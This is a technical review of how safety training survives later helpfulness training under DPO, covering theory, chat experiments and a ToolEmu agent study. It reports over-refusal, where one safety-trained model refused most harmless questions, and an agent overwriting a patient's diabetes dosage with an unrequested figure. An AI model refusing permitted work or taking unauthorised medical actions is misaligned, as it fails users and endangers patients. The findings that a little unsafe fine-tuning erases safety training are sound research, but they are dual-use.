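$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Y(x)}\,\pi_r(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g(x,y)\Big)$$

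Here $Y(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula has the same form as the solution to a problem with one reward, where $\pi_r$ is the reference model, $g$ is the reward and $\beta/\lambda$ replaces beta. A developer can therefore train for helpfulness, run DPO on safety pairs with the resulting model as the new reference, and end up with the same policy as someone who optimized both rewards at once. Safety can also come first, provided each objective keeps its own beta, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

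*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. Updating on two pieces of evidence leads to the same conclusion in either order.

The ratio $\beta/\lambda$ sets how much safety counts. A smaller ratio means a larger $\lambda$, so the safety stage moves the model further. Developers don't know the ideal $\lambda$ in advance, so they have to try several values. Tran, Wachi and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained for helpfulness. Lower ratios made the model safer but often less helpful, and very low ratios combined with long training sometimes produced garbled text.

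The theorem also depends on the type of KL penalty. DPO's derivation uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over responses from the policy in training, and this puts the reward in an exponent. With the forward KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's responses, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $\beta/(\mu - r)$, where $\mu$ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Multiplying two such factors doesn't give the factor for the summed reward, so training in two stages would no longer match training on both rewards together.

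Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025), in *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization*, reach the same conclusion from the DPO loss itself. That loss depends on the policy only through its log-ratios to the reference model. At the exact optimum, a dataset therefore shifts the relative log-probability of two responses by a fixed amount, whatever the reference model. If $\pi_0$ is the source model, and $\pi_S$ and $\pi_H$ are versions of it trained only on safety and only on helpfulness, the model trained on both in sequence satisfies

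$$\log \pi_{S,H} = \log \pi_S + \log \pi_H - \log \pi_0 + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. This makes the theory testable, because anyone who has trained the two single-objective models can predict how the sequential one will score fixed responses.

### An example with three responses

Suppose a user makes a dangerous request and the model has only three possible responses. It can refuse, comply harmfully, or offer safe help, such as explaining the danger and suggesting an alternative. Let $\beta = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$.

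| | Refuse | Comply harmfully | Offer safe help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Helpfulness reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability before training | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After safety training | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| After safety, then helpfulness | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| After helpfulness training only | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| After helpfulness, then safety | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.56 |

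Safety training multiplies the weights of the two safe responses by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, which raises each to 1.48 and leaves the harmful response at 0.60. Dividing each weight by their sum, 3.56, gives the probabilities in the table. Helpfulness training then multiplies the weights of the harmful response and the safe help by $e \approx 2.7$. Reversing the stages gives the same final probabilities because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Safe help gains the most because both stages reward it.

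Plaut measures safety persistence by comparing three models: one trained on safety alone (S), one on helpfulness alone (H), and one on safety and then helpfulness (S,H). With the probability of avoiding the harmful response as the safety score, the example gives

$$\frac{\text{Safety}(S,H) - \text{Safety}(H)}{\text{Safety}(S) - \text{Safety}(H)} = \frac{0.77 - 0.31}{0.83 - 0.31} \approx 88\%$$

This figure depends heavily on how much the helpfulness labels favour the harmful response. Raising its helpfulness reward, and leaving everything else alone, changes the result as follows:

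| Helpfulness reward of the harmful response | Its probability after helpfulness only | Its probability after safety, then helpfulness | Safety persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.23 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 15% |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 6% |

In every row, the odds of the harmful response are 7.4 times lower than they would have been without the safety stage. Even in the last row, then, the helpfulness reward has outweighed the safety reward without the model forgetting anything. A fall in safety scores after helpfulness training is therefore not enough to show forgetting. The remedy may also differ from the one for forgetting, since a developer facing this problem needs to change the helpfulness labels or give safety more weight. With a helpfulness reward of 3 for the harmful response, doubling $\lambda$ to 2 brings that response's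 probability back down to 0.23.

The persistence measure can also make the model seem safer than it is. At a helpfulness reward of about 2.6, the probability of the harmful response returns to 0.60, where it was before any training. Persistence is still 42%, because helpfulness training alone would have raised the probability to 0.92.

### A rough check against trained models

Published reward margins allow a rough check of the additive formula. On the harmlessness pairs in HH-RLHF, Bhandari and colleagues measured a margin of 0.925 after safety training alone and −0.362 after helpfulness training alone, both relative to the same base model. Adding these gives a predicted margin of 0.563 for a model trained on both. They measured 0.707 when safety came first and 0.609 when it came second. On the helpfulness pairs, the formula predicts 0.223, and they measured 0.283 with safety first and 0.228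 with safety second.

This is fairly good agreement, but it doesn't show that the models reached the optimum the theorem assumes, because small changes to a network's weights have roughly additive effects on its log-probabilities whether or not training has converged. The margins are also averages over pre-written responses, so the models' own answers could depart further from the theory. Wachi and colleagues usually got similar behaviour from training in either order, though the results differed noticeably at one setting.

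### Where the assumptions fail

Real datasets are limited, so a trained model learns only estimates of the two rewards. Wachi and colleagues prove bounds on the effects of the estimation errors, assuming that both rewards are linear functions of known features of the prompt and response. An estimate is uncertain when the training pairs contain little information about a response's features. One bound limits how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal one on the KL-penalized helpfulness objective. The other limits how far the trained policy's true safety can fall below the threshold when its estimated safety meets that threshold.

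Both bounds grow exponentially with the total uncertainty divided by $\beta$. The total includes the uncertainty about helpfulness, the uncertainty about safety multiplied by $\lambda$, and a term for choosing the wrong $\lambda$. If the total is 0.1, the exponential factor $e^{2 \times 0.1/\beta}$ is 7.4 at $\beta = 0.1$ but about 485 million at $\beta = 0.01$, which makes the guarantee useless. Training at a low $\beta$ may still work, but the theory can't rule out failure. The bounds also assume that training finds the best policy for the estimated rewards, so they don't cover errors from stopping early.

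The loss may have no finite minimum, although Tamine and colleagues have to assume that it does. In the Bradley-Terry model, annotators sometimes disagree, and their rate of disagreement determines the difference in reward. A typical dataset labels each pair only once, so a flexible enough model can keep lowering the loss by widening the margin indefinitely. How much each objective counts then depends partly on when the developer stops training, as well as on beta.

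The theorem also assumes that the model learns the right log-ratio for every prompt and response. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic, because supervised learning is guaranteed to be accurate only on data like its training data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that even with unlimited preference pairs, DPO's solution can be arbitrary for responses the data don't cover. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its data cover the whole response space, whereas reinforcement learning on a model's own responses needs only partial coverage because the model can explore.

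This matters for safety because helpfulness datasets may contain few harmful requests. The helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF share almost no prompts with the safety pairs. If a model had separate parameters for every prompt, helpfulness training would not change its answers to prompts outside the helpfulness data, and safety would persist completely. Real models share parameters across prompts, so learning to comply with ordinary requests can also change how they answer dangerous ones.

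*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that when responses share parameters, DPO can leave a model with a lower average reward than it started with, even with unlimited and perfectly labelled data. In the paper's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter, which can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. If nearly all the pairs compare A with C, DPO makes A more likely because it beats C, and this makes B, the best response, less likely.

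Tran and colleagues found a related side effect in a real language model. After safety training, tokens that lead to refusals became much more likely even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. The model had thus partly learned a tendency to refuse regardless of the request. Helpfulness training on harmless prompts alone could plausibly reverse this tendency, although the additive theory gives no reason to expect that.

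A second DPO stage retains the first objective only through its reference model, and other kinds of training may not have a reference model. *Understanding Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (2024) analyses DPO followed by supervised fine-tuning and finds that the sequence can miss parameters that suit both objectives, because each phase ignores the other's loss. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that order can also matter when a model trains on its own outputs, since each stage changes the data for the next. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids this problem, but it returns if a team samples new pairs from its safety-trained model.

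### The case that models spring back

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make a much more pessimistic prediction in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to return a model to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, and that a more thoroughly aligned model returns faster.

Their argument treats training as data compression. A model that predicts a text well can encode it in fewer bits, so a model with limited capacity compresses its training data best overall by favouring the largest dataset. Their theorem considers a huge pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller set of later fine-tuning data. As the fine-tuning data grow, the model gets worse at compressing the other two datasets, but compression of the alignment data worsens faster, by a factor roughly equal to the size of the pretraining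 dataset divided by the size of the alignment dataset. If the pretraining dataset were 10,000 times as large, compression of the alignment data would worsen about 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

However, the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together. In sequential training, the later stages leave out the pretraining data, so the same pull may not operate. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, which the researchers list as their main theoretical limitation.

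Their experiments are more directly relevant. In one, they fine-tuned Llama models on example responses and saved three checkpoints. Training a later checkpoint to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse. This held in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

In another experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe data started out safer, but their safety dropped faster and ended up lower. The decline then levelled off, which they took as a sign that the models were close to their pretrained behaviour. The same pattern appeared with positive and negative film reviews. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining, which seems to conflict with the evidence Bai and colleagues cite that larger models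 forget less.

These results show that a small amount of unsafe data can undo a large amount of safety training. They are weaker evidence about helpfulness training, because the second stage was designed to teach the opposite of the first. The experiments also all used supervised fine-tuning, which has no reference model to keep the model close to its earlier behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the elasticity account but finds that training examples differ greatly in how much reversion they cause, so the content of the later data matters as well as its quantity.

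Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different explanation for the same rebound. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the tokens in the new data and lowers the others in proportion to how likely the model currently thinks they are. The model's favourite tokens therefore face the strongest downward push, whatever the new data contain. In the simplest version of their formula, this rebound force is

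$$-\,p_+ \sum_i a_i^2 \;+\; p_- \sum_i b_i^2$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the probabilities that the model's response will be aligned or not. The $a_i$ are the probabilities of each possible next token in responses that turn out aligned, and the $b_i$ are the same for the rest. If every aligned response begins with the same word, the first sum is 1. If there are 100 equally likely openings, it is only 0.01. Safety training that teaches one stock refusal should therefore be much easier to reverse than training with varied refusals.

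To test this, they trained models on four safety datasets, ranging from a fixed refusal template to responses in many styles. At the same level of safety, models trained on the narrower datasets lost it faster. The same thing happened in the test closest to helpfulness training, where the second stage used Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset. This suggests that developers can reduce the loss by varying their safety data.

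Two of their other findings complicate the idea that models simply return to their pretrained state. Models trained to misbehave also rebounded after a few steps on benign data, so the instability isn't specific to good behaviour. Safety training had an effect that outlasted the change in safety scores. The researchers trained models on safe data for different lengths of time, reversed the training until safety scores matched the original baseline, and then reintroduced the safe data. Models with more initial training relearned faster.

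Huang and colleagues leave DPO to future work, but there is some reason to expect a weaker rebound with DPO. It compares two responses to the same prompt, and at the first token the proportional reductions from the two responses cancel, leaving a push away from the rejected response's first token and towards the preferred one's. The cancellation isn't exact at later tokens, where the responses have diverged, but the first token often largely determines whether a model refuses.

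The additive theory and the elasticity account differ most clearly on harmless data. The additive theory predicts that helpfulness pairs that never favour harmful responses will leave safety unchanged, however many there are, while the elasticity account predicts that almost any further training will reduce it somewhat. The Alpaca results seem to fit the elasticity account better, at least for supervised fine-tuning. Ivison and colleagues' DPO results fit the additive theory better, since safety fell sharply only after training on the datasets whose labels probably favoured toxic answers.

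## Chat experiments that train in both orders

Four chat studies ran DPO for safety and then for helpfulness, or the reverse. Depending on the study, either nearly all or only about half of the safety gain survived the helpfulness stage. According to the additive theory, helpfulness training should lower safety only to the extent that its labels favour unsafe answers, and the order of the stages shouldn't matter. Both predictions hold fairly well when researchers score fixed responses, but less reliably when they score responses the models generate.

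### Scores on fixed responses

Bhandari and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA on up to 9,000 pairs per stage, with one pass over the data and $\beta = 0.3$. They trained in both orders on HH-RLHF and again on PKU-SafeRLHF. The reference model changed between stages, but they always measured margins relative to the original model, so the margins after each stage are on the same scale.

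The scores come from 1,000 held-out pairs per objective. The original model has a margin of zero and an accuracy of 50% by definition.

| Dataset | Training | Safety margin | Safety accuracy | Helpfulness margin | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Safety only | 0.925 | 67.0% | −0.508 | 38.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness only | −0.362 | 41.1% | 0.731 | 66.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Safety, then helpfulness | 0.707 | 61.4% | 0.283 | 57.8% |
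| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, then safety | 0.609 | 59.7% | 0.228 | 55.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety only | 14.071 | 95.6% | 0.761 | 51.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness only | 1.318 | 73.5% | 0.622 | 67.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety, then helpfulness | 16.930 | 95.9% | 1.575 | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, then safety | 13.184 | 95.4% | 1.230 | 57.4% |

On HH-RLHF, a single stage of training on either objective harmed the other. Safety training lowered helpfulness accuracy to 38.1%, so on most helpfulness pairs the model favoured the better response less than the original model had. Helpfulness training similarly lowered safety accuracy to 41.1%.

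Helpfulness training also lowered safety when it came second. The safety margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707 and accuracy fell from 67.0% to 61.4%. Safety persistence was 83% by margin and 78% by accuracy. Safety training had raised the odds of the safe response over the harmful one to about 22 times their level under the original model. After helpfulness training, they were still about 11 times that level. Helpfulness training alone would have cut the original odds by more than two thirds.

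Helpfulness declined more in the reverse order. Later safety training reduced its margin from 0.731 to 0.228 and its accuracy from 66.1% to 55.4%. The same persistence formula gives about 60% for helpfulness. The additive formula predicts almost exactly the 0.228 margin, so the larger decline doesn't mean that the model forgets helpfulness more easily.

Results were very different on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness training alone raised safety accuracy to 73.5%, probably because the preferred responses in its helpfulness pairs were mostly benign. When helpfulness training followed safety training, the safety margin rose from 14.071 to 16.930 and safety accuracy stayed at about 96%.

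That increase probably has little effect on what the model writes. At a margin of 14.071, the log-probability gap between the two responses had already grown by 47, which multiplies the odds by more than $10^{20}$. (The paper describes the log-probabilities as whole-response totals in one place and per-token averages in another, but a change of 47 per token is not plausible.) The test could also miss a moderate loss of safety, because the safe response would still be much more likely than the other.

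The helpfulness margins on this dataset are also misleading because they can rise without accuracy improving. Safety training raised the helpfulness margin by 0.761, more than helpfulness training did, yet helpfulness accuracy barely moved from 50%. A few pairs with very large gains probably pulled up the average. When safety training came second, the helpfulness margin roughly doubled while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Bhandari and colleagues reasonably treat the fall in accuracy as the better evidence. On PKU-SafeRLHF, safety therefore survived later helpfulness training, but later safety training somewhat reduced helpfulness.

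For comparison, the team used the same procedure on objectives that have little to do with safety. With HelpSteer2 pairs ranked by verbosity or coherence, the second stage cut the verbosity margin by 7% when verbosity was trained first, and the coherence margin by 22% when coherence was trained first. With UltraFeedback pairs ranked by instruction following or honesty, training on either objective strongly improved both. For example, adding honesty training raised the instruction-following margin from 8.195 to 15.114.

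The second stage can therefore weaken, preserve or strengthen the first objective, and the effect of each stage on its own is a good guide to which will happen. The team's gradient measurements also gave little evidence that the second stage worked directly against the first. However, all these results come from one model and one random seed. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error in the difference between two accuracies is about two percentage points, so the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

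### Which pairs lose ground

A modest average loss could include large losses on a few pairs. To check, Bhandari and colleagues computed a second score for every pair by subtracting the rejected response's average log-probability per token from the preferred response's, without using a reference model. They then split the pairs into quarters by their score after the first stage and measured how each quarter's scores changed during the second stage. Negative values in this table are losses.

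| Pairs | Second stage | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter | Share of pairs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF safety | Helpfulness | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF helpfulness | Safety | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 | 39.3% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF safety | Helpfulness | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness | Safety | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 | 51.3% |

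The paper's summary almost certainly mislabels the first row as helpfulness pairs. The average change it gives, a loss of 0.013, matches the four safety quarters.

Nearly half of the HH-RLHF safety pairs improved during helpfulness training. The losses were mainly in the half of pairs where the safety-trained model preferred the safe response least or preferred the harmful one. Losses there matter more because a small change can switch which response the model prefers. The losses are small, but for two 50-token responses, a loss of 0.025 per token cuts the odds of the safe one by a factor of about 3.5.

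HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs had the opposite pattern, with the largest losses in the highest-scoring quarter. Some of that may be regression to the mean, since pairs selected for high scores tend to score closer to average later. A high score also doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned much about that pair in the first stage, because fluent wording also makes a response more likely.

None of these scores measures what the model would write, and the Portuguese model that Menezes and colleagues trained shows that scores and generated responses can differ greatly. The margin could also fall without any change in behaviour, if the model still refuses almost every time. Fixed pairs also can't show whether the model has started refusing harmless requests or how it responds to a jailbreak.

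### What GPT-4 made of the models' answers

Wachi and colleagues tested generated answers as part of their work on SACPO. They started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a supervised fine-tuned model that gives both benign and harmful responses, and trained it with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the starting model, judging helpfulness on 129 benign prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They kept the two sets separate because, in early trials, GPT-4 had rated safe models as more helpful than the researchers thought they were.

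These are the win rates against the starting model, where 50% means no improvement. The numbers in brackets are the beta values for each stage.

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only (0.1) | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| Safety only (0.01) | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| Helpfulness (0.1), then safety (0.01) | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| Helpfulness (0.1), then safety (0.025) | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| Helpfulness (0.1), then safety (0.05) | 72.2% | 69.7% |
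| Helpfulness (0.1), then safety (0.1) | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| Safety (0.01), then helpfulness (0.01) | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Safety (0.01), then helpfulness (0.025) | 63.8% | 76.1% |
| Safety (0.01), then helpfulness (0.05) | 67.2% | 73.8% |
| Safety (0.01), then helpfulness (0.1) | 67.2% | 80.7% |

In the last row, safety training kept almost all of its effect. The safety win rate went from 81.1% to 80.7%, and helpfulness training alone at the same beta gave 49.0%, so safety persistence was about 99%. But this came with a weaker helpfulness stage. Its beta was ten times higher than the safety stage's, which kept the model much closer to its reference. It also raised the helpfulness win rate only from 60.5% to 67.2%, while helpfulness training alone reached 79.2%.

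Lowering beta to 0.05 or 0.025 gave the helpfulness stage more freedom, but the model was less safe and no more helpful. At 0.01, its answers were less helpful than the starting model's, even after helpfulness training. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the model may have been unable to represent the ideal policy, or that the optimization went wrong, but they have no firm explanation.

A low beta in both stages may have let the model drift too far, which may also explain the garbled text in some of Tran and colleagues' runs. GPT-4's safety scores for this model also varied more, with a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points over three rounds of judging, compared with about one point or less for the others. The team never ran the opposite order with a beta of 0.01 in both stages, so the bad result isn't evidence that the order matters.

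A win rate based on 83 prompts has a standard error of roughly four to five percentage points. The standard deviations in the paper don't include this error, because they cover only the variation between rounds of judging. GPT-4's instructions for scoring safety also called for more helpful information once a response was safe. A blunt refusal could therefore lose to a more informative safe answer, so the safety score partly measures helpfulness.

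Helpfulness training barely changed the safety of this Alpaca model, but it made two other models much less safe. The team trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF and Pythia-6.9B on PKU-SafeRLHF, first for helpfulness and then for safety, and the safety stage reversed the damage in both. The Alpaca runs also used PKU-SafeRLHF, so whether helpfulness pairs damage safety evidently depends on the model and training settings as well as on the pairs.

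### Two studies with larger losses

In *OrthAlign*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran plain DPO as a baseline for a method meant to protect earlier training. They started from a Llama 3 model with supervised fine-tuning and used 10,000 safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 10,000 helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. To measure safety, they used the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the model's answers to harmful requests from AdvBench. To measure helpfulness, they compared answers to AlpacaEval prompts.

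| Training | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 66.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 75.1% | 62.4% |

The paper's table of training orders misprints the safety-first result, so the figures in that row come from its main comparison of methods.

Helpfulness training removed 24 of the 44 percentage points that safety training had added. Safety persistence was 54%, because helpfulness training alone left the model slightly less safe than it was at the start.

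This loss looks too large for the additive theory to explain. Safety training alone multiplied the odds of a harmless answer by about 10.7. If it had the same effect when combined with helpfulness training, 87% of answers would have been harmless, but Lin and colleagues measured 66.5%. The 87% is a rough estimate, because averages over many prompts don't combine this neatly. Still, a shortfall of 20 points suggests that the second stage partly erased the first, as well as adding a competing preference.

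Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, also found signs of a substantial loss of safety. They trained Llama 2 7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, first for safety and then for helpfulness. They compared plain DPO with their own method, which adds a term to the second stage's loss to preserve the first objective. GPT-4 preferred their method's answers to plain DPO's on 76–77% of the prompts that tested safety, but on only 53–56% of those that tested helpfulness. Plain DPO was thus considerably less safe than the modified method and no more helpful. The comparison didn't include a safety-only model, though, so it can't show what share of the original safety gain was lost.

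The helpfulness data is one likely reason Lin and colleagues saw so much more forgetting than Bhandari and colleagues. The PKU-SafeRLHF helpfulness pairs that Bhandari and colleagues used gave the model further training in safe behaviour, and UltraFeedback probably provides less of it. The data can't be the whole explanation, because Ivison and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback left another model's safety scores unchanged, although they used different tests.

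The intensity of training may matter too. Lin and colleagues made three passes over their data at twice the learning rate that Bhandari and colleagues used for a single pass. They also started from a model with no earlier preference training, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had been through its developer's full process. They scored generated answers, which may reveal losses that scoring fixed pairs doesn't. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

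### Whether the order matters

A fair test of order must give each objective the same beta in both orders. Three of the studies allow this comparison. For SACPO, only one pair of runs qualifies, with a beta of 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for safety. Each cell gives the safety score and then the helpfulness score, on that study's own scale.

| Experiment | Safety first | Helpfulness first |
|---|---|---|
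| Bhandari and colleagues, HH-RLHF | 61.4 / 57.8 | 59.7 / 55.4 |
| Bhandari and colleagues, PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.9 / 58.7 | 95.4 / 57.4 |
| Wachi and colleagues, matching betas | 80.7 / 67.2 | 79.3 / 62.7 |
| Lin and colleagues | 66.5 / 72.3 | 75.1 / 62.4 |

In the first three rows, the order made little difference, as the additive theory predicts. The differences are all small enough to be chance, although training for safety first did slightly better on *both* objectives every time. If each stage had partly overwritten the one before, the objective trained last should have had the advantage.

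Adding the effects of the two single stages predicts the margins on PKU-SafeRLHF a little less well than those on HH-RLHF. The predicted safety margin is 15.389, and the measured values were 16.930 with safety first and 13.184 with safety second. For helpfulness, the predicted margin is 1.383, and the measured values were 1.575 and 1.230. The measured values differ from the predictions by 10–14%, which is still fairly close given how large the safety margins are.

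In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the objective trained last did have the advantage. Ending with safety training made the model 8.5 points safer, and ending with helpfulness training made it 10 points more helpful. A developer could therefore recover some safety by moving the safety stage to the end, but would lose some helpfulness.

Safety training can make a model much less helpful if the safety data contain many refusals. Lou and colleagues altered PKU-SafeRLHF to include harmless but unhelpful refusals, then trained for helpfulness first and safety second. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 62.5% of 200 harmless questions after one epoch of safety training and still refused 46% after five.

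The earlier helpfulness training seems to have left no benefit. On the helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the team's own method to the sequentially trained models 78–82% of the time, but to models with only safety training 64–69% of the time. This pattern held for both model sizes and both sets of prompts. The team used the altered data in only one order, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order, but it shows that training for safety last can produce severe over-refusal.

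### Losses over three or more stages

Developers may add further objectives after safety and helpfulness, and the losses can accumulate. Lin and colleagues added a third DPO stage on truthfulness for both the Llama model and a Mistral model, using either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2 for the later stages.

| Model and later data | Harmless answers before DPO | After safety and helpfulness | After truthfulness as well |
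|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 46.7% | 66.5% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 46.7% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 20.2% | 51.0% | 27.1% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 20.2% | 45.1% | 39.2% |

Safety fell in all four cases. With UltraFeedback, the Llama model gained 44 points from safety training but ended only 6 points safer than it was before any DPO. Truthfulness doesn't obviously conflict with refusing harmful requests, so these results are hard to explain as the model learning to prefer harmful answers. The truthfulness pairs may have rewarded detailed, direct answers and so encouraged compliance. Lin and colleagues didn't report a model trained on truthfulness alone, which would have helped separate that effect from forgetting.

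Lou and colleagues ran an artificial experiment with almost no conflict between objectives. They invented four special tokens and trained a model in four DPO stages, each of which rewarded the presence of a different token. A single response could contain all four tokens and so satisfy every objective. After plain sequential DPO, the first token appeared in 10.7% of responses, the second in 1.3%, the third in none and the fourth in 99.7%.

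The additive theory can't easily explain this, because nothing in the later stages trained the model to drop the earlier tokens. The result shows that a series of DPO stages can erase earlier training even when the objectives are compatible. Safety training is probably harder to erase, because refusing a dangerous request draws on what the model has already learned about harm, while a meaningless token has no connection to anything else it has learned.

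## An experiment with tool-using agents

An agent's safety depends more on careful action than on refusal, unlike the safety measured in the chat experiments, so the same sequence of training may affect it differently. To test this, Plaut trained four models with DPO for safety and then for helpfulness, and found that 84% of the safety gain survived on average. However, the helpfulness training barely made the models more helpful, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a more effective helpfulness stage would affect safety.

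Plaut posted the paper in March 2026 and wrote in its title that safety training "persists". In the August revision, Plaut added a fourth model and a second LoRA setting, and changed "persists" in the title to "may persist".

### How ToolEmu scores an agent

ToolEmu consists of 144 tasks with simulated tools. The agent reads an instruction and a list of tools, then chooses a tool and an input for it. A second language model, the emulator, makes up a plausible result. This repeats until the agent writes "Final Answer". A third model, the evaluator, then scores the whole record, called a trajectory. For each task, the evaluator has a list of risks and missing details, which the agent is not given.

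Both scores run from 0 to 3. A safety score of 3 means the agent's actions certainly created no risk, and a score of 0 means they are likely to cause severe harm, such as a loss of over \$1,000, irreversible damage or danger to people. A helpfulness score of 3 means the agent very likely completed the task. ToolEmu's original helpfulness instructions overlapped heavily with safety, so Plaut removed the parts that mentioned safety.

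In one task, a user says that a patient needs a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B tried to update the record without reading it and got an error. It then looked up the existing orders, found one for 1,000 mg twice a day, and overwrote it with 1,500 mg, a number nobody had given it. The evaluator gave this trajectory 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

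After safety training, the same model noticed that the request didn't include a dose. It asked the user to confirm the new dose and the medication, and changed nothing. This response scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness, which Plaut thinks may be slightly generous.

The benchmark's safety score favours caution because it covers only the tool calls that an agent makes. An agent that does nothing will usually get full marks, even if someone needed it to act. Asking the user a question ends the task, because no simulated user replies, so an agent that would have finished the job properly after one answer loses helpfulness points for asking. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), which Plaut co-wrote, gives ToolEmu agents an explicit option to quit when a task seems too risky.

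### The pairs and the training runs

Plaut expected the source models to behave safely and helpfulness training to make them less safe. But all 16 open-weight models in the study scored poorly on safety. They had what Plaut calls a "bias for action", usually acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The models had little safe behaviour to lose, so Plaut trained the source models for safety first.

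To build the preference pairs, Plaut ran 27 model configurations on all 144 tasks, which gave 3,888 trajectories. The open-weight models produced too few safe trajectories, so the 27 include nine OpenAI models. Two evaluators, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, scored every trajectory. Each pair has two trajectories for the same task whose scores on the chosen objective differ by at least 2. The safety and helpfulness datasets each contain between 10,151 and 13,380 pairs.

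The four source models were Llama 3.1 8B, NeMo 12B, Phi 4 14B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Plaut trained each model on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on one and then the other in both orders, and on a combined score, using beta values of 0.05 and 0.1. The main runs used LoRA matrices of rank 16. Plaut also tried rank 64, where the larger matrices give training more freedom to change the model.

For each of three random seeds, Plaut split the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing. Plaut trained each model on one evaluator's scores and tested it with the other evaluator, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning the first evaluator's quirks. This design gives 240 trained models at rank 16.

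### How much safety persisted

The safety persistence formula introduced earlier gives 0 if helpfulness training completely reversed the safety training, and 1 if it had no effect on safety. For Llama at $\beta = 0.05$, the average safety score across the two evaluators was 2.46 after safety training alone, 1.495 after helpfulness training alone and 2.39 after safety followed by helpfulness. Safety persistence was therefore

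$$\frac{2.39 - 1.495}{2.46 - 1.495} \approx 0.93$$

Plaut uses helpfulness training alone as the baseline because the source model's score reflects its developer's decisions. This choice makes little difference here, since using the source models as the baseline gives an average of about 86% at $\beta = 0.05$.

Helpfulness persistence is the same measure with the objectives swapped. The averages in this table are Plaut's, and the figures for individual models are calculated from the paper's scores at rank 16.

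| Source model | Safety persistence, β = 0.05 | Safety persistence, β = 0.1 | Helpfulness persistence, β = 0.05 | Helpfulness persistence, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 89% | −10% | −21% |
| NeMo 12B | 79% | 64% | 24% | 27% |
| Phi 4 | 76% | 77% | 40% | 7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88% | 106% | −11% | 1% |
| Average | 84% | 84% | 11% | 4% |

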